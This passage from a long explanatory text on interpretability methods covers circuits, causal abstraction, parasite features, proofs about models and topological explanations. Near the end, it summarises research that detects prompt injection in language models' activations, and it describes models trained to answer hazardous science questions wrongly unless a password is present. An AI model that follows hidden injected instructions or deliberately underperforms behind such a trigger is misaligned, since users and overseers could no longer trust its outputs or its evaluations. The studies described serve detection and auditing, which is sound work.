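*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a general framework. Anyone who explains a network chooses a set of questions about it (and how much each question counts), a class of allowed explanations, such as circuits or linear probes, and a measure of error, D. The expected error of an explanation e is then:

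L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

In the table, the questions are the five kinds of run, weighted equally, and the allowed explanations are the four rows. D counts wrong outputs, so L is the last column. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. Three explanations tie at zero if the researchers ask only about runs without intervention, but only "A and B" is left if they ask all five questions.

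On runs without intervention, "A alone" and "B alone" both have a true error of exactly zero. Ten million more runs would narrow the error bars, which show how far a measured score may lie from the true one, but would not separate the two explanations. New questions can help. As long as some allowed explanation answers all of them correctly, adding questions can remove explanations from the tie for first place but cannot add any.

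In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, because a redundant route may become active only in some contexts. Where explanations remain tied, the paper recommends reporting all of them ("either unit is enough") rather than choosing one arbitrarily. A supplier can still choose questions that favour its own explanation, but the framework makes that choice visible. The bank can ask which questions the supplier used to score "financial distress" and which rival explanations would have scored the same.

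### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

If a network has only a few neurons, researchers can list every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed "exclusive or", meaning its output was on when exactly one of its two inputs was on.

They first searched for circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are on", and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, 45,543 in all. In a second search, they started from two algorithms for computing "exclusive or" and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

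Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the counts, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

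These totals include some trivial disagreements. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, the final neuron can be read as "the first signal is off" or as "the first signal is off and the second is on". The readings differ only when both signals are off, which never happens in that circuit.

Other disagreements are real. A neuron in the same circuit was most active when neither input was on, less active when one was, and least active when both were. The neuron can be labeled "neither" or "not both", depending on where a reader puts the cut-off between active and inactive. Each label is part of a complete, consistent account of the circuit, and all the accounts predict the same outputs.

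Nobody can list every valid circuit in a language model, though a network that has to perform many tasks may have fewer of them. Size alone does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. A supplier therefore still has to report whether it looked for other circuits, even if the one it found scores perfectly.

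### How causal abstraction works

Causal abstraction makes precise the claim that a network carries out an algorithm by requiring the two to respond alike to matching interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains this with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes only if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

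To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They choose a base input, such as circle, circle, square, triangle. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no.
2. They choose a source input whose first pair does not match, such as circle, star, square, square.
3. In the algorithm, they replace the base's result for the first pair with the source's. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm answers yes.
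4. In the network, they find the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair and patch them from the source run into the base run.
5. They check whether the network now answers yes as well.

They repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate a score:

interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree / all swaps tested

The fourth step depends on knowing which neurons to copy. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with hand-chosen weights in which two neurons encode the difference between the first two inputs, one for positive differences and one for negative. Both neurons are zero exactly when the inputs match, so copying these two is enough.

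Trained networks usually spread such a result over many neurons that also encode other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible transformation that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates, then reverse the transformation. In a network trained on the matching task, a simple rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm.

Researchers usually find a map with distributed alignment search, which trains the map by gradient descent until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. This optimises the map for the same kind of test that the researchers later report. Testing on held-out inputs guards against a map that has memorised its training examples, but the score still depends on both the network and the map.

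### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that every layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart and that every output can still be reached from every layer. It also assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

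If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect use the activation to identify the input, then produce the answer that the algorithm would give. We then learn almost nothing from the fit about how the network works.

Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible maps, an algorithm for the task reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random parameters. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model.

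The maps' accuracy fell from perfect to low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the training data. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general rule. Training also failed to find some of the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. On the matching task, one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent however the researchers set up the map.

One response is to allow only simple maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, limits its definition to linear maps that cannot lengthen an activation, and notes that more than one alignment may still exist. The restriction rests on the assumption that models store concepts linearly. This seems to hold for many concepts, but Sutter and colleagues say nobody can take it for granted.

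Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a map by what it predicts. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even under a contrived map, because the map gives control over the network, but they argue that not every such claim is a good explanation. A child who uses the algorithm above to solve the matching task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. Likewise, an explanation of a network should hold for inputs other than those used to find it. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in another currency.

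Both responses help against the flexible maps, but neither is a complete defence. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the model, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that pushes the output one way or the other. Swapping the joined feature then changes the output, even though the model never uses the property to determine it. The misleading patch in the three-unit toy network was a special case of this.

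The researchers first tested an absurd algorithm on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The algorithm writes a singular verb after a man and a plural verb after a woman. The model doesn't do this, and writes "is" after both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". Yet the researchers found a map, consisting of a rotation and a linear adjustment of two coordinates, that let them strongly shift the choice of verb by swapping the subject's gender. The map also worked on sentences not used to train it.

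Anyone could reject that algorithm by reading the model's ordinary output. Their second case was more deceptive. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and it is reasonable to suppose it carries the 1. To test this, the researchers copied the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with the right map.

But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent. The model therefore hardly needed the supposed carry feature, unless other parts of the model compensated for its loss, which the researchers cannot rule out. They could also use the same carry information to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

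Such maps provably exist whenever the inputs are well enough separated, and a similar result has been proved for pure rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation is linear and never lengthens an activation, so a rule that allows only maps with those two properties would still let some parasite features through.

The bank's supplier could make this mistake without knowing it. If it trains a map to find "financial distress", the map might combine a direction that separates worried letters from calm ones with an unrelated direction that makes the assistant refuse. Swaps would then change decisions on new letters as the supplier predicted. Removing the feature and counting ordinary refusals would be a useful further test.

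The supplier could also check where unedited letters lie. When Sutter and colleagues mapped a genuine feature that distinguishes singular from plural subjects, ordinary sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, both kinds of input lay in the region where the output stayed the same, and only the edit moved one of them out of that region.

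### Four axioms for a valid interpretation

Interchange-intervention accuracy compares final outputs, so it does not directly check that the network's intermediate steps match the algorithm's. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms that also cover the intermediate steps. The idea comes from program analysis, where engineers study a simplified version of a program to learn about the original.

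The analyst divides the network into consecutive steps and writes a readable program with the same number of steps. For each step, the analyst also supplies one translation from activations to the program's symbols and another from symbols back to activations. At every step, each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a stated source.

| Axiom | What the analyst does | What has to agree |
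|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the network and the program from the start up to the same step | The translated activations and the program's symbols |
| Component equivalence | Gives one step of the program the network's own translated state | The program's result and the network's next translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | Lets the program do everything up to a step, translates back and lets the network finish | The final output and the network's normal output |
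| Component replaceability | Lets the program do one step only and returns the rest to the network | The final output and the network's normal output |

The axioms about prefixes are necessary because small errors can add up. If each step is wrong for at most 1 per cent of inputs, ten steps together could be wrong for 10 per cent, and the single-step results guarantee nothing about a hundred steps together. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the well-known study of modular addition had tested the steps individually but not in combination.

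Checking the axioms takes little effort. The analyst runs test inputs, which need no labels, counts the violations and calculates a confidence interval for ε. If 300 loan letters produced no violations, for example, the 95 per cent interval would include error rates up to about 1.2 per cent. Every interpretation satisfies the axioms if ε is large enough, so a supplier's claim that its explanation "satisfies the axioms" is uninformative unless the supplier also reports ε.

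Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to the modular addition network and to a new two-layer transformer that judged whether a logical formula could be true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model classified 99.76 per cent of the test set correctly. According to their interpretation, the first layer reads the clauses and the second tests combinations of true and false values for the variables. They present evidence that the interpretations of both networks satisfy the axioms.

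They consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two different programs might both satisfy them, so the axioms do not guarantee identifiability. The translations also need the same scrutiny as alignment maps, because a sufficiently complicated translation could perform computation that the analyst attributes to the network. The benefit of the axioms is that they require the analyst to give a definite account of every step, which few circuit studies do.

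### Proofs about a whole model

All these tests use a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover every input in a stated domain. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an explanation of a model to shorten such a proof.

Their models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each was a transformer with one layer and one attention head, about 8,300 parameters in all. For each model they proved a statement of this form, in which b is a number that the proof calculates:

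accuracy over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, each equally likely, ≥ b

The proof has two parts. The researchers first prove mathematically that a certain calculation never overstates a model's accuracy, whatever the model's parameters. They then run that calculation on a particular model's parameters to obtain b.

The simplest calculation tries every input. To avoid trying them all, the researchers worked out how the models found the largest number. Attention to a number rose by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its size, and the head copied the numbers it attended to. A proof that relies on this account can skip most of the inputs, but it has to assume the worst case for everything the account leaves out. The table gives averages over 151 models that the researchers trained from different random starts.

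| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Treat the model's three internal paths separately | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also use the account of how each path works | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The second proof is striking because it guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points below the first's, with about four million times fewer calculations. The third is much less useful as a guarantee. The models get 99.92 per cent right, but the unexplained parts of the network act like noise, and a proof must assume that all the noise combines in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to short proofs, because the worst case can grow quickly from one component to the next even if the actual noise is small.

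In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) see such proofs as a way to grade explanations. An accurate explanation should give a bound close to the model's real performance, and a simple one should allow a short proof. The grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. When Gross and colleagues left out one technique for calculating the bound, the third guarantee fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

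The bank's assistant is much more complex than these models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words instead of 64 numbers, there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-word texts, and a loan letter has hundreds of words. The bank would also have to define a correct loan recommendation exactly, which is much harder than defining the largest of four numbers.

### Proofs about circuits

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about circuits instead of whole models. It uses neural network verifiers, which are programs that calculate limits on what a network can output for a whole range of inputs. Its algorithms search for circuits in image-recognition models and can give three guarantees:

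- **Input robustness:** the circuit agrees with the model everywhere in a continuous region of inputs. Such a region could contain every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than a small amount in each pixel.
- **Robust patching:** the circuit still agrees with the model when the activations outside it take any value in a continuous range.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing superfluous, under one of several exact definitions of what that means.

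The second guarantee covers a range of replacement values, so it does not depend on a single choice of ablation, but someone still has to choose the range. The circuits were also substantially more robust than those from standard methods.

These guarantees are local, since they hold only for the image regions the researchers chose. Gross and colleagues observe that existing methods for verifying particular models mostly establish this kind of local robustness, and that the computation they require tends to grow steeply with model size. Text raises a further difficulty, because no word lies halfway between "missed" and "early". A continuous region around a letter would mostly contain points that correspond to no letter, while leaving out real letters that express the same facts differently.

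### Why a proof does not establish a label

Suppose the supplier proves that a circuit gives the same recommendation as the loan assistant for every letter in some large set. The proof covers which parameters the circuit contains and which outputs follow from which inputs. The feature's label, "financial distress", is not part of the proof, so the proof would still be correct if the supplier renamed the feature "anxious writing".

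In the networks that compute "exclusive or", the 85 circuits matched the network perfectly, yet each still had hundreds of possible interpretations. Someone can therefore be certain that a circuit is right without knowing whether a neuron in it means "neither" or "not both".

Proving a label requires defining the concept as exactly as the circuit and then proving that the two correspond. This is possible for the models that find the largest number, since "larger" has an exact meaning for whole numbers. Nobody has defined financial distress exactly enough to classify every letter. The supplier can still test the label, for instance with calm letters from people in serious financial trouble and anxious letters from people who are not, but the results will be statistical evidence that depends on who classified the letters.

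### Whether there is one true explanation

Realists hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that interpretability research should find it. Causal abstraction appeals to them because it defines what it means to carry out an algorithm. If two incompatible explanations both get perfect scores, realists conclude that the tests are too weak and that researchers should look for interventions that tell the explanations apart, as forcing the units on and off did for A and B.

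Pragmatists regard an explanation as a simplified model built for a purpose, such as predicting or controlling a network's behaviour. Several explanations can be good at once. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms. The two describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, so nobody needs to decide which is true.

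*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side, but holds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is a fact about the network. The paper also argues that realists need identifiability more than anyone, since evidence that fits several algorithms cannot show which is the true one. Geiger and colleagues start from an objective definition of implementing an algorithm but reach a similar position, because they think which implementations explain anything depends on what people want to predict.

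The dispute makes no difference to much of the bank's work. The technical team can monitor a feature that reliably predicts refusals, whichever of several accounts of the assistant is true. The compliance team has a harder job, because a refused applicant expects to hear the reason, and there may be more than one. If "financial distress" and a second feature were each enough for the refusal, an accurate answer would have to name both.

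## Topological explanations and the evidence for them

Researchers can also explain the loan assistant without naming any of its parts. Suppose the supplier reports that in one middle layer, the activations for refused letters form a cluster separated by a gap from all the others. If the refusals depend on that gap, the gap is a topological explanation of the refusals, whichever neurons or features create it.

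### What makes an explanation topological

A mechanistic explanation requires researchers to take a network apart, as *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes. A topological explanation instead relies on properties of a whole pattern, such as the number of clusters in a set of points or the average number of steps between two members of a network. Stretching or bending the pattern does not change these properties. An oval has the same topology as a circle because each encloses one hole, but cutting either open changes its topology.

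In *Topological Explanations*, the philosopher Daniel Kostić uses the spread of an infection as an example. If 12 people are arranged in a ring and each meets only the two people next to them, an infection that starts with one person takes six steps to reach everybody. If that person also meets the one directly opposite, it takes only three. The people and the disease are the same in both cases, and only the pattern of contacts differs.

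Kostić sets four conditions, known as the T-schema, for saying that the topology of a explains something about b, where a and b are often the same thing. Rabiza (2026) applies them to AI in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*.

| Condition | Requirement | The bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | a has a topological property F | Refused letters form a separate cluster |
| T2 | b has an empirical property G | The assistant refuses 30 per cent of letters |
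| T3 | If a had had F′ instead of F, b would have had G′ instead of G | Without the gap, the refusal rate would be different |
| T4 | That a is F answers the question why b is G | The gap answers the bank's question about the refusal rate |

T3 separates an explanation from a correlation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still does not prevent the storm. The supplier can establish T1 by examining activations and T2 by counting refusals, and still have no evidence for T3. Rabiza prefers evidence from an intervention that changes the topology. Where that is impossible, he accepts mathematical proof, simulation, sound causal reasoning or several kinds of evidence that agree.

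Even Kostić's example needs checking against T3. He writes that the infection would have spread more slowly in a regular or a random network than in a small-world network, which combines tight local groups with a few long-range contacts. The ring supports the comparison with a regular network. But a random network with the same number of contacts usually has shorter paths than a small-world network, so an infection should spread at least as fast in it.

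### Two classes on a line

Rabiza's clearest case comes from the researcher Chris Olah. A small network receives a number x and has to tell two classes apart:

- Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3.
- Class B runs from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1.

A hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and applies a function that only rises, such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). One such unit can stretch, squeeze or reverse the line, but A stays between the two parts of B. The output layer makes a single cut, which can't put A on one side and both parts of B on the other. Adding more layers with one unit each doesn't help, because each layer keeps A in the middle.

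Two hidden units are enough. One can switch on at −1/2 and the other at 1/2:

h₁ = σ(20(x + 1/2))

h₂ = σ(20(x − 1/2))

| x | Class | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | B | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 0 | A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

With two hidden units, the network can separate the classes by answering "A" whenever h₁ − h₂ is above 0.5. In the T-schema, the network has one hidden unit (T1), fails to separate the classes (T2), and would succeed with two units (T3). The failure is mathematically necessary, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

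The proof supports a narrower claim than Rabiza's wording does. It shows that a network with two units could separate the classes, but not that training would find the right weights. It also depends on the rising function, because a single unit that squared its input would separate the classes by putting A at or below 1/9 and B at or above 4/9. Rabiza generalises that data with n dimensions need n + 1 hidden units. That holds when one class surrounds the other, like a ring around a disc, but two classes on opposite sides of a straight line need only one unit.

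### Persistent homology on seven points

Each of a language model's activations has thousands of coordinates, so nobody can look at their shape directly. Persistent homology finds clusters, loops and voids in them by calculation. A loop can reflect something that repeats. The forum post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that some features for the days of the week and the months lie in a circle.

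Take six points at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, and a seventh point well outside it, at a distance of 3 from the nearest corner. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a distance ε and connect every two points that are no farther apart than ε.
2. Fill in every triangle whose three corners are all connected, and do the same for larger groups of points.
3. Count the clusters and the loops that remain unfilled.
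4. Raise ε from zero and record the values at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears.

| ε | What happens | Clusters | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every point is alone | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | The hexagon's sides connect | 2 | 1 |
| 1.73 | Each corner connects to the next but one, and triangles fill the hexagon | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | The distant point joins | 1 | 0 |

The result is a barcode, in which each cluster or loop has a bar running from its birth to its death. Five of the seven cluster bars run from 0 to 1, one runs from 0 to 3, and one never ends. The loop's bar runs from 1 to 1.73. Plotting each bar's birth against its death gives a persistence diagram, which contains the same information. Researchers usually treat long bars as structure and very short ones as noise.

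### A Mapper graph of the same points

Mapper produces a simplified map of the data. It also has four steps:

1. Give every point a number. Here it is the point's horizontal position, which is −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1 for the corners of the hexagon and 4 for the distant point.
2. Cover the range of numbers with overlapping intervals, for instance −1.2 to −0.3, −0.6 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 1.2, plus one around the distant point.
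3. Within each interval, group the points that lie close together, say less than 1.2 apart.
4. Draw a node for each group, and connect two nodes if their groups share a point.

The left and right intervals each contain three corners, which form one group. The middle interval contains two corners at the top and two at the bottom, which form separate groups because the top and bottom are 1.73 apart. Each middle group shares one corner with the left group and another with the right group, so the graph is a ring of four nodes, with a separate node for the distant point.

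If the researcher groups points less than 1.8 apart instead of 1.2, the four middle corners become one group, and the ring turns into a row of three nodes. The loop depends on a setting the researcher chose, so a reviewer who receives a Mapper graph should ask to see it at several settings.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved in 2007 that small changes in the data change a persistence diagram only slightly. For the construction above, if each point moves by at most δ, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2δ. Every birth and death then shifts by at most 2δ, although bars of length 4δ or less may appear or vanish. If each of the seven points moved by at most 0.05, the loop's bar, now 0.73 long, would still be at least 0.53 long.

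The guarantee covers small movements of points but not the addition of new ones. A point added at the centre of the hexagon would be exactly 1 away from every corner. At ε = 1, six triangles would fill the hexagon as soon as its sides connected, so the loop would never appear. One additional letter could therefore remove a loop from the bank's diagram. The theorem also applies only to persistence diagrams, so it does not guarantee that a Mapper graph will be stable when its settings change.

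More importantly, the theorem relates data to a diagram and does not involve the model's output. If the seven points are activations and the next layer uses only their vertical position, the loop could be stable and still have no effect on what the model does. A loop may even exist in an untrained model, which null tests can check.

### Rabiza's cases, from proof to pictures

Rabiza assesses how well individual published studies support T3. He concludes that many offer candidate explanations, not established ones. The table ranks the main cases by how strongly they support T3.

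| Case | Proposed explanation | Support for T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes on a line | Too few hidden units cause the failure | Mathematical proof |
| Predictions about people in a social network | Certain connections lead to a prediction | Researchers delete connections and the prediction flips |
| Filters in image networks | A loop of filters helps with unfamiliar images | Researchers impose the loop, but never remove a learned one |
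| Random network architectures | A mixture of short and long paths raises accuracy | Correlation, with an argument from network theory |
| Forecasts of test accuracy | Long-lasting holes go with good performance on new images | Correlation |
| A map of newsgroup messages | Scattered clusters lead to errors | A picture |

The social-network case uses a graph neural network, a model whose input is a network. The model predicts that someone will play basketball because many of their friends like ball games. An early tool, GNNExplainer, only estimated which connections mattered, using gradients. CF-GNNExplainer (2022) looks for the smallest set of connections whose deletion flips the prediction, then reruns the model to confirm the flip.

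This is direct evidence about the shape of the input, not the shape of anything inside the model. Deleting a friendship removes both a connection and the information that the friend plays basketball. Researchers could separate the two effects by replacing the friend with another basketball player who does not know the rest of the group. If the prediction then changed, the pattern of connections itself would matter.

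In the filter study, Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019) examined the first-layer filters of image networks, each of which responds to a simple pattern in a small patch of the image. Using persistent homology and Mapper, they found that trained filters tend to form a loop of edge detectors, rotated through every angle. Networks with a clearer loop did better on new data.

To test this, Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained three otherwise identical networks on handwritten digits. They fixed one network's first layer to an ideal loop of edge filters and another's to random filters, and let the third learn its own. On photographs of house numbers, the network with the ideal loop was substantially more accurate than the other two. Rabiza counts this among the best evidence in the literature, but notes that it shows only that adding the loop helps, since nobody removed a loop that a network had already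 learned.

The experiment has a second weakness. The ideal filters differ from random ones in topology, but they also detect edges, which alone might explain the benefit. Better controls would include filters that form a loop without detecting edges, and edge filters with some angles missing, so that they form an arc. The arc would still be an imperfect control, because a network with missing angles cannot detect some edges. Rabiza acknowledges the general problem that changing a topological property usually changes several other properties too.

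In the architecture study, Stier and Granitzer (2019) turned random graphs into 10,000 networks and trained them to recognise digits. Accuracy was higher in networks whose units differed more in eccentricity, the number of steps from a unit to the one farthest from it. Rabiza accepts this as an explanation, arguing that short paths help training signals travel and long paths allow more processing. That argument makes the claim plausible but does not test it. The graphs ranged from 50 to 500 vertices and from 97 to 4,365 edges, so size could account for part of the effect. A stronger test would rewire networks while keeping the numbers of units and connections fixed.

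Corneanu and colleagues (2020) connected units whose activations rose and fell together and measured the holes in the resulting graph. They used these measurements to predict accuracy on unseen images, with errors of 4.6 to 8.45 per cent, without using any test images. This method could help decide when to stop training, but the result supports only a predictive claim. To support a causal claim, researchers would need to train networks to have shorter-lived holes, keep accuracy on the training images the same, and check whether accuracy on new images fell.

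Another correlational study, by Purvine and colleagues (2023), found that differences between layers stayed the same across 100 training runs when only the random initialization or the sample changed. Adding noise to images weakened both the topological structure and the model's accuracy. Noise could cause both effects independently, so this result doesn't show that one depends on the other.

The lowest-ranked study is by Spannaus and colleagues (2024), who drew Mapper graphs of a text classifier's predictions. The classifier often confused messages from a newsgroup on atheism with messages from one on religion, and in the graph these messages formed scattered, overlapping clusters. The two newsgroups share much of their vocabulary, which would explain both the overlap and the errors. The researchers did not test whether separating the clusters would reduce the errors. Rabiza concludes that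 the graph makes the errors easier to understand but does not satisfy the T-schema.

He is also reluctant to accept cases where the designers built in the dependence, such as GSNAc, a classifier that labels a node by comparing its neighbourhood with those of labelled nodes. He regards that dependence as trivial because no mathematical fact requires it. This standard is too strict for an auditor. If a bank's model refused applicants by a written rule about their connections, that rule would be excellent evidence of why it refused them.

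### Adversarial inputs in six language models

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, used persistent homology to study attacks on six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset contained about 62,000 inputs, some clean and some poisoned by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model reads for a user.

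At each layer, they recorded each input's activation at the last token as one point. They drew 64 samples of clean points and 64 of poisoned points, with 4,096 points in each sample, and calculated a barcode for each sample. They reduced each barcode to 41 numbers, such as the number of loops and the average distance at which clusters merged. After removing numbers that largely duplicated others, they trained a logistic regression to tell clean samples from poisoned ones. It made no errors in any of the six models, at any layer they tested.

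Poisoned samples were generally more spread out. Their points merged into clusters at larger distances, and they had fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression". However, the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the 70-billion-parameter model, and one of the measures reversed in the last layer of two other models.

The classifier judged samples of 4,096 inputs rather than single inputs, which makes its perfect accuracy less impressive. Fay and colleagues also report simpler classifiers that judged one activation at a time in Mistral 7B. Those trained on the raw activations were right between 87 and 99.5 per cent of the time in the first layer, and at least 99.5 per cent from layer 8 onwards. Some did much worse, down to 62 per cent, when an autoencoder had first compressed the activations. A classifier that is right 87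 per cent of the time on single inputs would almost never be wrong in a majority vote over 4,096 independent inputs of the same kind.

The training and test samples must also have shared many activations, because 64 samples of 4,096 points require 262,144 points for each class, more than four times the size of the whole dataset. A smaller trial reduces this concern for later layers, where 30 samples of 100 points gave perfect results.

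A third difficulty is that a poisoned input contains an additional task, so the change in shape might come from the extra text rather than the attack. Inserting a harmless instruction of the same length would help distinguish the two.

The link to behaviour is weaker still. Fay and colleagues divided the attacks into those the model carried out, refused or ignored, and measured how evenly the points around each activation spread in different directions. In the middle layers, the spread was more even than for clean inputs when the model carried out or ignored the attack, and less even when it refused. A more even spread therefore does not show that an attack succeeded.

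They next trained two models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous science unless the prompt contained a password. The classifier again separated the two conditions perfectly, but the pattern was less consistent. In the first layer of Mistral 7B, clusters merged at larger distances without the password, while several later layers showed the reverse. The two sets of prompts also differed because only one contained the password.

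Another test used attacks that people had designed to get past existing defences. The clean sample had 12 loops and the attack sample had 4. However, the attack sample was probably smaller, and smaller samples tend to have fewer loops. Every point starts as its own cluster, and the barcodes started with 64 clusters for the clean sample and 50 for the attacks.

Fay and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation in one layer against that of the neuron with the same number in the next layer, and compared the loops in these plots for clean and poisoned inputs. In a more informative control, they shuffled the neurons and the difference between clean and poisoned inputs disappeared, so it depended on how particular neurons changed between layers.

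*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, 2026) adds some independent support. In smaller models, including BERT, adversarial inputs changed the loops and voids in attention maps, which record how strongly each word draws on the others. In both studies, the researchers measured how the shape changed with the input, but did not change the shape to see what happened to the output.

The bank could use a barcode to flag an unusual batch of letters. It could not use the barcode to identify the letter with the hidden instruction or to give a reason for refusing one applicant, because the barcode describes the whole batch.

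### Following shapes through layers and training

An ordinary barcode describes one layer, but *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) used zigzag persistence to follow clusters, loops and higher-dimensional holes from layer to layer. In each layer, every prompt is a point, and the method connects it to its nearest neighbours. It then keeps the connections that two adjacent layers share and uses them to match the holes in one layer with those in the next. For example, if four prompts form a ring in layers 5 to 9, the method records a single loop that appears at layer 5 and lasts until layer 9.

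They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 16 subsets of 500 prompts. The models appeared to process prompts in four phases. Neighbourhoods changed quickly in the early layers, became stable in the middle, went through a transition, and then rearranged a final time. *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations* (2026), by the same team, extended the method to three newer models, using film reviews.

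Gardinazzi and colleagues also removed layers in which the neighbourhoods had changed little. The shortened models performed about as well as those produced by existing pruning methods. This is an intervention, but on whole layers rather than their topology, so it also removes everything else those layers do. Since other methods achieved similar results, the experiment doesn't establish that the holes accounted for the result.

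Training can change these shapes quickly. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both. Most of the topological change came early in training, peaking briefly and then stabilising rapidly. An auditor who relies on a barcode should therefore make a new one after any fine-tuning, however short. The study varied the training data, so it also does not establish whether the change in shape caused the change in behaviour.

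Mapper studies of language models mostly explore how texts group together. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) found that a RoBERTa-Large model fine-tuned to judge whether texts were offensive had divided their embeddings into regions that matched its own predictions, even for ambiguous texts. This description is useful but hardly surprising, because a classifier computes its predictions from those embeddings and will often treat nearby texts alike.

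*Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) adds language-model agents that explain the graphs. One agent summarises or compares the texts in a part of the graph and proposes what they have in common. Another checks whether the proposed explanation is robust by using perturbations, which are small deliberate changes. The paper applies this method to BERT and three related models, which the team fine-tuned on two linguistic tasks.

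The agents intervene to test a node's description. If the label is "verbs in the past tense", perturbations can reveal that it fits poorly, but not whether the model would behave differently if the node were connected to other parts of the graph. This check is closer to scoring the label of a sparse autoencoder feature than to ablating the feature.

### Whether topology stands alone

Philosophers disagree about whether topological explanations are a distinct kind of explanation or abstract descriptions of mechanisms. Kostić is one of the autonomists, who hold that some topological explanations need no underlying mechanism. Their opponents include Carl Craver and William Bechtel.

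The autonomists mainly argue that the same topology can explain the same behaviour in systems with different parts. The ring of contacts explains how many steps an infection needs, whoever the people are. The autonomists also argue that some systems are too interconnected to take apart, because each component's behaviour depends on so many others. Rabiza thinks large neural networks may be this interconnected, and that their global properties may therefore explain behaviour that individual neurons cannot.

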